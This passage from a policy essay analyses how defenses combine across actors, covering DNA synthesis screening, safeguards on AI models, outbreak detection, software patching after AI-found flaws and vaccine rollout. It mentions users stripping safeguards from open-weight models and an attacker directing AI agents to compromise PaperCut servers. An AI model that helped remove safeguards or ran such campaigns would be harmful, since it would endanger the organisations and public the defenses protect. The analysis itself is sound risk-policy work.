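A vote helps only if the free driver respects it, and a country that feels endangered may not. But a country acting alone would risk sanctions or attempts to undo its work, so it might stop short of its preferred level even without a formal rule.

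### When one actor misjudges

Actors who want the same thing can still do too much, because they may make different mistakes. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it.

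Suppose five laboratories could each release a program that spreads between computers and repairs a dangerous flaw. The program might save everyone a lot of trouble, or it might crash hospital equipment around the world. Its true value is either +1 or −1, and each laboratory estimates that value with a normally distributed random error (standard deviation 1). A laboratory favors release if its estimate is above zero.

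| Who has to favor release | Harmful program goes out | Beneficial program goes out |
|---|---|---|
| The only laboratory able to release it | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | more than 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

The risk of a harmful release rises from 16% with one laboratory to 58% with five independent laboratories, even though each is just as careful. A majority vote almost removes the risk and rarely blocks a beneficial release.

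Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors in this position talk to each other and pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each should ask what it would imply if no one else were in favor, and require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. Bostrom and his coauthors also consider leaving the choice to a vote or a suitable institution.

These precautions take time, which matters when an attack is coming. They could also add to the delay when capable actors are already holding back in the hope that someone else will pay. Waiting tends to be the greater danger when a defense is expensive and clearly useful, while the unilateralist's curse tends to be worse when a step is cheap, hard to reverse and of doubtful value.

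The curse applies to some extent even to asteroid deflection. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* notes that an early mission is more likely to respond to a false alarm, while a late one costs more and leaves less room for failure. Kendal and colleagues add that a deflection could accidentally put an asteroid on course to hit Earth on a later pass.

Giving every participant a veto protects against reckless action, but it turns a best-shot defense into a weakest-link one, because the most reluctant participant now decides. According to SMPAG's lawyers, the United Nations Security Council could authorize a nuclear mission against an asteroid despite the treaties that forbid it. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the authorization. If they judged as independently as the laboratories, all five would approve a beneficial mission only 42% of the time. In practice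 they would share evidence, which should raise that figure, but they might also use their vetoes for reasons unrelated to the asteroid.

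## Defenses that need every operator or jurisdiction

Some defenses are weakest-link by design because any participant can veto them. Others depend on many participants because the threat can move to wherever protection is missing. Common examples are screening orders for synthetic DNA, safeguards on powerful AI models, and national outbreak detection systems. In each, one gap can undo much of the other participants' work, though how much depends on details that the minimum rule leaves out.

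### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Much vaccine and cancer research relies on this service. It could also supply somebody who wants to make a dangerous virus, so some companies screen their orders. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes how a company compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and finds out who the customer is.

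According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards agree that providers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", one that could help somebody build a dangerous biological agent, providers should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 known providers of all kinds, only 69 of which have screening that outsiders can identify.

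That is less than 10% of providers, counted by number rather than market share. Some companies screen without advertising it, and most of the largest ones screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members have promised to screen, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Both figures can be right if the companies that don't screen are numerous and small. For this defense, the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their capacity, because an attacker needs only one seller.

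Even providers that promise to screen may do it badly. In a published test that Zakaria and colleagues cite, 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested, shipped genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus to a customer who should not have received it. IFP says the test's methods were hotly debated, but that several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening is inadequate. If so, screening by every provider would currently give little protection.

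The law does not yet require much more. The table shows the legal position in the three jurisdictions that have gone furthest, apart from New Zealand, where a bill has stalled.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Who has to comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Government considering a law |
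| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The American policy is the most detailed. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified DNA suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that a federal agency has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years.

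Private buyers are exempt, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap in screening.

Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the British government was considering a law that might require laboratories to screen customers and orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) says the European proposal includes fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. It also notes that China and India have no national policy, although large Chinese providers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

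Laws elsewhere often cover only part of the problem. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that Singapore's export controls apply to synthetic DNA, but its domestic law on biological agents lists only natural pathogens. France lists synthetic DNA too, but has not told providers how to screen for it.

DNA providers have little incentive to screen beyond what the law requires. Screening costs money, while the harm from misused DNA falls mostly on others, and nobody may trace the material to its maker. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. On a typical gene-length order of $70 to $210, the human check adds between 7% and 20%, and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. The lower price removes most of the excuse for not screening, but it does not give providers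 a positive reason to screen.

### Does one careless provider undo the rest?

Zakaria and colleagues describe protection as set by the least strict provider, which is the minimum rule. IFP disagrees, arguing that this view covers only whether the system blocks an order. It leaves out people who never try because they fear an investigation, and people the police catch after a failed attempt. If would-be attackers cannot tell which providers screen, partial coverage can protect everyone.

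A calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that providers that screen orders catch 90% of the dangerous ones. An attacker whose order fails tries another provider, unless the failed order leads to an arrest. The table shows the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding.

| Providers that screen | Refusals have no consequences | Half of refusals lead to arrest | Half lead to arrest, but attacker knows who doesn't screen |
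|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 18% |

The last column shows a strict weakest link, where coverage gives no protection until it is complete. In the middle column, each additional provider helps more than the one before. An attacker who feared arrest as much as he wanted success would not try once coverage passed about 74%. But the assumption about arrests is generous. If only one refusal in ten led to an arrest, the attacker would still have an 80% chance of success at 80% coverage.

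IFP's own model is more elaborate but has a similar shape. In it, coverage below 50 or 60% brings little benefit, and above that the risk falls quickly. The paper aims for more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and for 90% of them to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It calls the 80% a target because nothing special happens at exactly that point. Sentinel Bio staff wrote the paper, and Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, so they have an interest in the conclusion that incomplete screening is worth paying for.

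The paper supports this with the case of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. This evidence applies less well to someone planning a single attack, who gives the police far fewer chances to catch him. A thief who takes a car every week will eventually take one with a transmitter, and his arrest prevents all his later thefts. This difference may explain why the paper's model, unlike the LoJack example, shows almost no benefit at low coverage.

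To keep attackers uncertain, IFP advises against public lists of the providers that screen, but researchers who must buy from certified suppliers need some way to identify them. A law that binds every provider in a country avoids this conflict, because an attacker then has to assume that any of them may screen.

The number of participants may also grow. Benchtop synthesizers print DNA inside a laboratory, so each owner could become a separate link. The American policy requires these machines to block any job that verified screening software has not approved, so a few manufacturers do the work that would otherwise fall to every laboratory. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They add that technical advances could make screening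 less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it a lower priority.

### Safeguards on AI models

Developers of powerful AI models train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter prompts and watch accounts for signs of misuse. These measures protect less when users can turn to another provider or to an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can also remove an open-weight model's built-in safeguards, or weaken them by accident.

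They also found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release. One company can release the kind of model that another has judged too dangerous.

Safeguards on the best closed models therefore give the public full protection only until an open-weight model catches up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

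A software company might use those months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, though its customers would still have to install the repairs. But the months are short for a defense that takes years to spread. If operators take five years on average to adopt a defense, and their lags are exponential as in the earlier model, 5% will have it after three months and 10% after six and a half.

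Moonshot also strengthened its own link. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing knowledge should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to supply what the model never learned. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the public still received a far more capable hacking tool. Moonshot's precaution will also protect less if another developer publishes an equally capable model without removing such material.

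The capability available to an attacker is that of the strongest model without working safeguards. Suppose four models have capabilities of 90, 85, 80 and 40 on some dangerous task, and only the first two have working safeguards. The attacker can use a capability of 80. Protecting the third model would cut this to 40, while protecting only the fourth, or adding safeguards to the first two, would leave it at 80.

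At first, only developers near the frontier have to take part in these defenses. Özcan and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, but most of them are far too weak to matter. The group that has to take part grows over time, because a capability that only three companies can reach this year may be within reach of thirty a few years later. An agreement among today's leading developers would then no longer cover everyone with that capability.

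The rule is also looser than a strict minimum because running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware, and many people who would misuse a convenient service won't go to that trouble. The harm from a missing safeguard also depends on how much the model adds to its user's abilities. An IFP paper describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology laboratory tasks. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not help substantially with the full set of tasks, although participants with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The paper, whose writers helped to fund the trial, predicts that later models will help more. If that is right, the same gap in safeguards will become more dangerous as models improve.

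### Detecting outbreaks

An infectious disease can start in any country and spread to the rest. The International Health Regulations, a WHO treaty that binds almost every state, require each country to be able to detect outbreaks on its territory. If a government judges that an event could become an international emergency, it must tell the WHO within 24 hours.

Countries score themselves every year on their capacities to detect and respond to outbreaks, such as laboratories and trained staff. *Health security capacities in the context of COVID-19 outbreak* (Kandel, Chungong and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the scores of 182 countries on a five-level scale. It found that 104 countries (57%) were at the top two levels of readiness for a new infectious disease, while 32 (18%) were at the bottom two. Most countries scored better on detection than on their other capacities. Scores tend to rise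 with national income, and the WHO's African region has the lowest average.

Those figures describe the world just before COVID-19, and governments have reasons to rate themselves too highly. Independent ratings have limits too, because they measure what a country could do, and its government may still act late or badly. The United States ranks first of 195 countries in the Global Health Security Index, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes, yet more than a million Americans died of COVID-19.

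The West African Ebola epidemic shows how much harm slow detection can do. It began in a village in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. By the end, the virus had infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, most of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

A government that detects an outbreak may also have reasons not to report it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A country in this position bears the harm of reporting while most of the benefit goes to others, much like the clinic in the earlier model, which stops at the level of protection that suits it.

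Even so, how early an outbreak is detected depends on the country where it starts, which may not be the slowest, so national detection is not a strict weakest link. Suppose an outbreak begins with one case, is equally likely to start in any of 100 countries, and doubles every week. Ninety countries would detect it after three weeks, when there are 8 cases, and the other ten after ten weeks, when there are 1,024. The average number of cases at detection is about 110, and the ten slow countries account for 93% of it.

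Detection is a weaker-link defense because the slow countries matter most and improving even one of them helps. If one slow country catches up with the ninety faster ones, the average falls by about 10 cases, whereas it falls by less than 4 if all ninety notice a week earlier. Under the minimum rule, improving one slow country would achieve nothing until the other nine had improved too.

Countries with good laboratories can also make up for some of what others miss. If monitoring at a few large airports caught every outbreak by seven weeks, when it would have 128 cases, the average size at detection would fall from 110 cases to 20. That would help the rest of the world more than the people near the source, because an outbreak found at seven weeks is already 16 times as large as one found at three.

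### When rich countries prepare and poor ones cannot

Wealthy states are adding to their defenses. Hospitals in Britain are starting to use a test that reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, which could help doctors recognize an unknown pathogen in its first victims. King's College London's *Britain's biological security strategy* describes the test's spread from a handful of hospital groups towards thirty. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an institute for early detection and faster vaccine development, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

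Even if such investments allow a rich country to absorb the harm from powerful AI models, that is arguably little evidence that releasing the models with fewer restrictions is safe for other countries. A model released in one country is soon available in others that have few security engineers, weak hospitals and no quick way of reaching the developer. An attack that closes a British hospital for a day might close one in a poorer country for weeks. A government in a civil war may also face armed groups that use the same tools.

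Some defenses are easy to copy. Airports around the world adopted similar security checks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Other defenses consist mostly of software, which costs little to reproduce, or can be bought from foreign companies. Countries that rely less on computers also have less to lose from cyberattacks, and those with few doctors may have the most to gain from AI. Withholding a model to protect such countries could do more harm than releasing it.

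These replies work best for defenses that need little besides the product itself. Vaccines also need refrigeration, staff and public trust. According to IFP, the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Software is faster to copy, but someone still has to run it. Buying protection from abroad can also leave a country dependent on its supplier.

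Rich countries protect themselves when they help poor countries prevent pandemics, because pandemics cross borders and every country's defense depends partly on laboratories elsewhere. A cyberattack on a separate hospital system harms that hospital's patients but does not make other countries less safe, so the reason to help prevent it is justice or generosity. Self-interest may therefore lead rich countries to fund outbreak detection while leaving poor countries to deal with local harms alone.

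Pandemic surveillance and the control of common diseases may also compete for staff. A donor-funded program that hires a country's few trained microbiologists to look for pandemic threats protects the donors, but it can leave fewer people to deal with cholera and measles, which kill more of the country's citizens. The government would then be right to value the program less than the donors do, and it may cooperate only if it also gets help with those diseases.

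### Would some inventions require every state to police?

All three of these defenses can work despite some gaps. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that a future technology might require defenses with almost no gaps. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

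His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known this before they studied the question. If ordinary people had been able to make a bomb from common materials, a few would have done so, and cities might not have survived.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that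 it is false.

For a technology like easy nuclear weapons, he considers extremely effective policing in every country, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone. A rough calculation shows why it would matter if one country didn't take part. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If every state stopped 99.9% of them, 8 would remain. If states with just 1% of the world's population stopped nobody while the rest still stopped 99.9%, about 88 would remain. Even 8 might be too many, so this level of policing might fail even if every country achieved it.

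One objection is that surveillance may be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. A government that can watch everyone all the time can also crush all opposition, and if the system were global, people would have nowhere to escape to and no outside power to help them. Bostrom acknowledges this risk and does not claim that surveillance is worth it today. His critics can reply that a system meant for an emergency would have to be built before anyone knew whether the emergency was real.

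The urn is also a questionable picture of invention because nobody can choose which ball comes out next, whereas governments and companies choose which research to fund and can try to develop protection before the danger arrives. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up defensive technologies, partly to avoid the concentration of power that global control would bring. Bostrom agrees that the order of inventions matters, but he doubts that anyone can steer research well enough to rule out a black ball. Both positions are hard to test because no black ball has been confirmed so far, and the history of technology would look much the same if one were still in the urn.

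A more practical objection is that dangerous projects usually need something besides knowledge. Where they depend on a material or service that few companies supply, controls on those companies can replace much of the surveillance of individuals. Synthetic DNA is the clearest current case. IFP reports that a search through more than 200 other points where governments might intervene against biological weapons found none as promising. Checking the orders of 200 gene synthesis companies is a much smaller task than watching eight billion people. This works only while the companies remain hard to replace, and a technology like Bostrom's easy bomb is dangerous because it needs no such supplier.

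## Defenses invented once and adopted by many

One laboratory can discover a way to verify AI systems, but every developer has to use it. Many other defenses follow the same pattern. Inventing them is a best-shot problem, but they must then be tested, produced and installed, and each of these stages has its own delay and its own rule for how individual efforts combine. Every stage is unusually well documented for software patches and COVID-19 vaccines.

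### From a flaw to a patch

Finding software flaws that intruders can use is a best-shot task, because one capable team's discovery helps everyone who runs the program. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could repair their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them.

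According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws by May 22 and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By the same day, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches, according to figures carried by Openwall (2026), a software security project. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* mistakenly gives 281 as the number of projects searched.

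The table compares these figures with the latest ones, which Anthropic (2026) published on November 2. The newer figures explicitly include flaws found by Anthropic's other models, so the two columns may differ in scope.

| Stage | Rule | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | Best shot | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside firms | Total effort | 1,900 | 6,376 |
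| Candidates those firms confirmed | Total effort | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | Total effort | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a patch | One group per project | 97 | 629 |

Reviewing follows the total effort rule because any qualified reviewer can take any candidate, and six firms share the work. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone straight to maintainers without this review, so they may include false alarms.

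Anyone can suggest a patch for an open-source project, but only its maintainers can add it to the official version, so every user waits for one small group. A product built from fifty open-source components depends on fifty such groups. Patching it is a weakest-link task, because an intruder may need only the component whose maintainers are slowest.

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532. Reported flaws without a patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them all even if no new reports arrived, though some of the flaws may never need a patch.

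Anthropic reported in May that the serious flaws that were patched took two weeks on average to fix. Some maintainers said they had too little time to design patches and asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Owners who search their own code don't have to wait for anyone else. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and companies using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the open-source total in November.

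Large open-source projects can also patch flaws quickly. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AI has therefore shortened this stage too, but mainly for organizations with enough people to handle the work.

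### Can the Glasswing figures be trusted?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand. He criticized Anthropic for asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

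Anthropic had given its reasons in May. Publishing details too early would help attackers, so the usual practice is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Most of the 90-day periods had just begun, and some maintainers issue patches without announcing them. But Anthropic also said the low number reflected a real problem, since its reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

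The 90-day explanation was reasonable in May but has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches in November had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no patch after more than five months. The true share is uncertain because the count misses some patches and some reports were duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, largely for that reason.

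Outsiders can now check more than Schneier could in June. Anthropic has published flaws in well-known programs such as OpenSSL and LibreOffice, and it posts a digital fingerprint of each finding it reports or plans to report, so anyone can later check the details against it. But most of the candidate flaws remain secret, and the firms that confirm them work with Anthropic. The large number of discoveries is good publicity for the company, so it deserves more suspicion than the small number of patches. The delay after discovery would matter just as much if another model had found the flaws.

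### From a patch to a protected computer

When a patch exists, each operator still has to install it. The telecommunications company Verizon measured how often and how fast this happens in its 2026 report on data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organizations. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the serious flaws that a US government catalog lists as already used by attackers, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the minority of flaws that were fully fixed, so the typical flaw stayed open for longer.

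These delays predate Project Glasswing. Verizon's data ends in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, and the number of such flaws that organizations had to fix had already risen by half. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. It comes from Qualys, a security company that supplied over a billion records for the analysis.

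More recent figures come from Detectify, which scans its customers' internet-facing systems for flaws. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, gives the results for 1,293 customers. Of the serious flaws open on the day of the count, 86% in the United States, 92% in Britain and 97% in the Nordic countries were more than 90 days old.

As Zorz notes, such a count does not show how fast teams usually work. Suppose an organization discovers one serious flaw a day, fixes 90% of them after 10 days and leaves the rest for 1,000 days. On a typical day, 9 of the quickly fixed flaws and 100 of the others are open, so about 83% of its open flaws are more than 90 days old even though it fixes most flaws in 10 days.

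The share fixed within 90 days is a better guide, and it differs between sectors. Consumer brands fixed 46% of their serious flaws in that time, technology companies 37% and public bodies 8%. If the lags were exponentially distributed, as in the earlier model, the average lag would be about five months for consumer brands and almost three years for public bodies.

Carelessness only partly explains why public bodies are slow to patch. Detectify's chief executive told Zorz that a security team may know exactly what to change, but another department may own the system, or an old supplier may have to do the work. Some services also cannot easily stop for repairs. Patching quickly is risky too. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) mentions recent American outages that seem to have resulted partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.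 It may therefore be sensible for an operator to wait a week to see whether a patch breaks anything.

Sometimes nearly everyone installs a security patch. In August 2026, ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, were using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* includes a report that only about 200 of more than 8,500 servers visible on the internet still had the flaw. Those 2% were easy targets, but the rest were protected from attacks using the flaw even though some servers remained unpatched.

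### Attackers who arrive within days

Operators may get little time to respond to an attack, as happened with PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On August 27, 2026, its maker warned that attackers were already using a new flaw against customers. Three days later, 47% of the installations that researchers tracked were running vulnerable versions (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Are Probing PaperCut Servers, and 47% Still Have No Patch*). Some of their operators may not have had a patch to install yet.

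On August 31, an attacker directing hundreds of AI agents began a campaign against PaperCut users and broke into the first victim's system in less than four hours. By September 2, GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, had counted at least 440 compromised systems. They belonged to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries and to others that GreyNoise could not identify. An operator who took the median of 43 days that Verizon reported, counted from the first warning, would have finished patching on October 9, more than five weeks after the attacks began.

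Even operators who patched promptly had to patch again, much as a country has to vaccinate each year's newborns. On September 1, PaperCut released a third emergency patch that replaced the second and corrected two faults, according to Cyber Daily's *PaperCut exploitation continues to worsen as company releases third emergency patch* (2026).

Most of the break-ins had not gone far when GreyNoise last looked, and the attacker had gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. That is partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the others, so the figure is a poor measure of how well they would have resisted.

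In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, officials had said that the surge in newly found flaws had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true, because AI can help attackers exploit old flaws faster without giving them new ones.

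For many of these victims, somebody had already found the weakness, and often a remedy existed, but the victim had not put it in place. Finding more flaws would not have helped those organizations, and could have made their lists of pending repairs longer.

### Does one unpatched school endanger the others?

Schools, colleges and other educational organizations accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut victims. A school that protected its own server did not become a victim just because another school failed to protect its own. The harm was mostly private by the two-question test, so installation was not a weakest-link stage for most of these organizations.

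The same campaign also hit 25 IT providers and printing resellers, and for them the answer may change. Suppose a provider can log in to the networks of 100 schools to maintain their systems. An intruder who takes over the provider may reach all 100, including those that patched their own software on the first day. The provider is a weak link for these schools, so patching its software matters far more than patching that of a school that connects to nobody.

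Automation also weakens the diversion effect, in which one operator's protection sends the attacker to another. The PaperCut attacker broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and did not need to choose between them. If an attacker can strike every vulnerable operator, each one that patches prevents a break-in and so reduces total harm.

AI therefore makes the slowest operators more likely to suffer, because they can no longer hope attackers will be too busy to notice them. But it also makes installation more like a total-effort defense, in which each operator's work counts whatever the others do. The exception is when an attacker needs only one victim, for example to steal a secret that many organizations hold, because then every holder has to keep the attacker out.

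### Vaccines

The best-shot stage for the first COVID-19 vaccines was very fast. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and two days later Moderna and American government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. They were this fast because researchers had spent years working out how to make vaccines against related viruses. The first vaccine authorized after a large trial came from Pfizer and BioNTech.

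| Stage | Rule | Date | Time since the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vaccine design | Best shot | January 13, 2020 | 2 days |
| First volunteer gets a dose | Best shot | March 16, 2020 | 65 days |
| First authorization after a large trial | Best shot or better shot | December 2, 2020 | 326 days |
| A quarter of people in rich countries have had a dose | Depends on each country | Spring of 2021 | About 1 year 3 months |
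| A quarter of people in the poorest countries have had a dose | Depends on each country | Late 2022 | Almost 3 years |

Trials are better-shot efforts because a second successful vaccine is still useful when the first is scarce or hard to store. Authorization is partly a separate step for each country, but a regulator can rely on evidence that another regulator has already examined. Britain authorized the vaccine first, and the World Health Organization approved it for emergency use before the end of December.

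Vaccine production follows the total effort rule, since doses from different factories add up. Everybody can use the same recipe, but only one person can use each dose, so doses are not a public good. Rich countries had ordered more COVID-19 doses than they had people, and India, which was supposed to supply much of the poorer world, halted most exports in the spring of 2021. By the end of that year, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten in low-income countries had.

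By 2022 vaccine doses were no longer scarce, but many poor countries lacked the staff and refrigeration to deliver them, and fewer people wanted them. Vaccination coverage in low-income countries eventually reached about a third. Software patches don't run short, because copying them costs almost nothing. But they can also go unused, since somebody has to find time to install them and accept a small risk that something will go wrong.

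AI has since shortened the design stage further. LinearDesign, a program that researchers at the Chinese AI company Baidu and their collaborators published in 2023, finds an optimal mRNA sequence for a COVID-19 vaccine in 11 minutes. In mice, its designs produced antibody levels up to 128 times those from a standard method. But design took only 2 of the 326 days in 2020, so even an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time.

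Vaccine trials took most of the year and are harder to shorten. AI can help researchers choose trial sites and prepare the data, but they still have to wait for volunteers to develop immunity and then for enough people in the comparison group to fall ill. Better vaccine design might save more time indirectly, if it produced a vaccine that worked in one dose or could be stored without a freezer.

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to get from a pathogen's genetic sequence to a vaccine ready for use in 100 days. That would have brought the first Covid-19 vaccine authorization forward by 226 days. If everything afterward had happened at the same pace, people in rich and poor countries would all have received their doses that much earlier, which could have saved many lives. But the poorest countries would still have reached 25% coverage about a year and a half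 after the rich ones.

### Protection by degrees

Vaccination does not fit the weakest-link rule well either, at least when the aim is to reduce illness and death. In the large Pfizer and BioNTech trial, 8 people fell ill in the vaccinated group, compared with 162 in a comparison group of about the same size. Vaccinated people got most of the benefit straight away, whether or not the rest of the world was vaccinated. Protection against severe illness lasted longer than protection against infection, which faded as the virus changed.

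Unvaccinated people are more likely to pass the virus on, at least for some time, and each infection gives it another chance to mutate. But these dangers rise with the number of infections, so vaccinating half of a country helps even if the other half never takes part. One country can prevent success only when the goal is eradication, as with smallpox and polio.

Who is unprotected matters as well as how many. Suppose the oldest tenth of a population would suffer 80% of the deaths from a disease, and a vaccine cuts anyone's risk of dying from it by 90%. Vaccinating that tenth first prevents 72% of deaths, and vaccinating everyone else prevents another 18%. A poor country that receives few doses can therefore still prevent many deaths if the doses reach the people at highest risk. Similarly, patching a hospital or a service provider with access to many networks should prevent more harm than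 patching a small office.

Total exposure also depends on how long operators go without a patch, so operator-years are again the best measure. Suppose 900 operators install a patch after an average of one month, and another 100 after three years. The first group is exposed for 75 operator-years and the second for 300, so the slowest tenth accounts for 80% of the exposure. One more operator that held out for ten years would raise the total from 375 to 385. Getting the slowest tenth to install the patch after one year instead of three would remove 200 operator-years, more than half of the original exposure, even if a few of the other operators never installed it.

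## What compressed invention does to each kind of defense

Compression makes both threats and defenses arrive sooner, so a defense that used to come before its threat will often still come first. But the defense protects people only once enough operators have adopted it, and compression gives them less time to do that before the threat arrives.

Write G for the time from the invention of the threat to the invention of the defense, which is negative if the defense comes first. Write L for the adoption lag of the participant everyone has to wait for. Under best shot, that is the fastest capable actor, and under weakest link it is the slowest operator. If attackers can use the threat as soon as it exists, the exposure window is

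W = G + L

When W is negative, the defense is in force before the threat arrives. If AI makes invention k times as fast and adoption a times as fast, the window becomes

W = G/k + L/a

### A shrinking head start

Suppose researchers would normally invent a defense 15 years before the threat, and the slowest operator needs ten years to adopt it. Everyone is then protected five years before the threat arrives. If invention becomes ten times as fast and adoption does not change, the defense comes only 1.5 years before the threat, and the world is exposed for 8.5 years until the slowest operator adopts it. Adoption would have to become about 6.7 times as fast to close that gap.

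A best-shot defense can still arrive in time under the same compression. If one capable actor needs half a year to put it in force, it is ready a year before the threat. The table also includes a defense that researchers invent five years after the threat.

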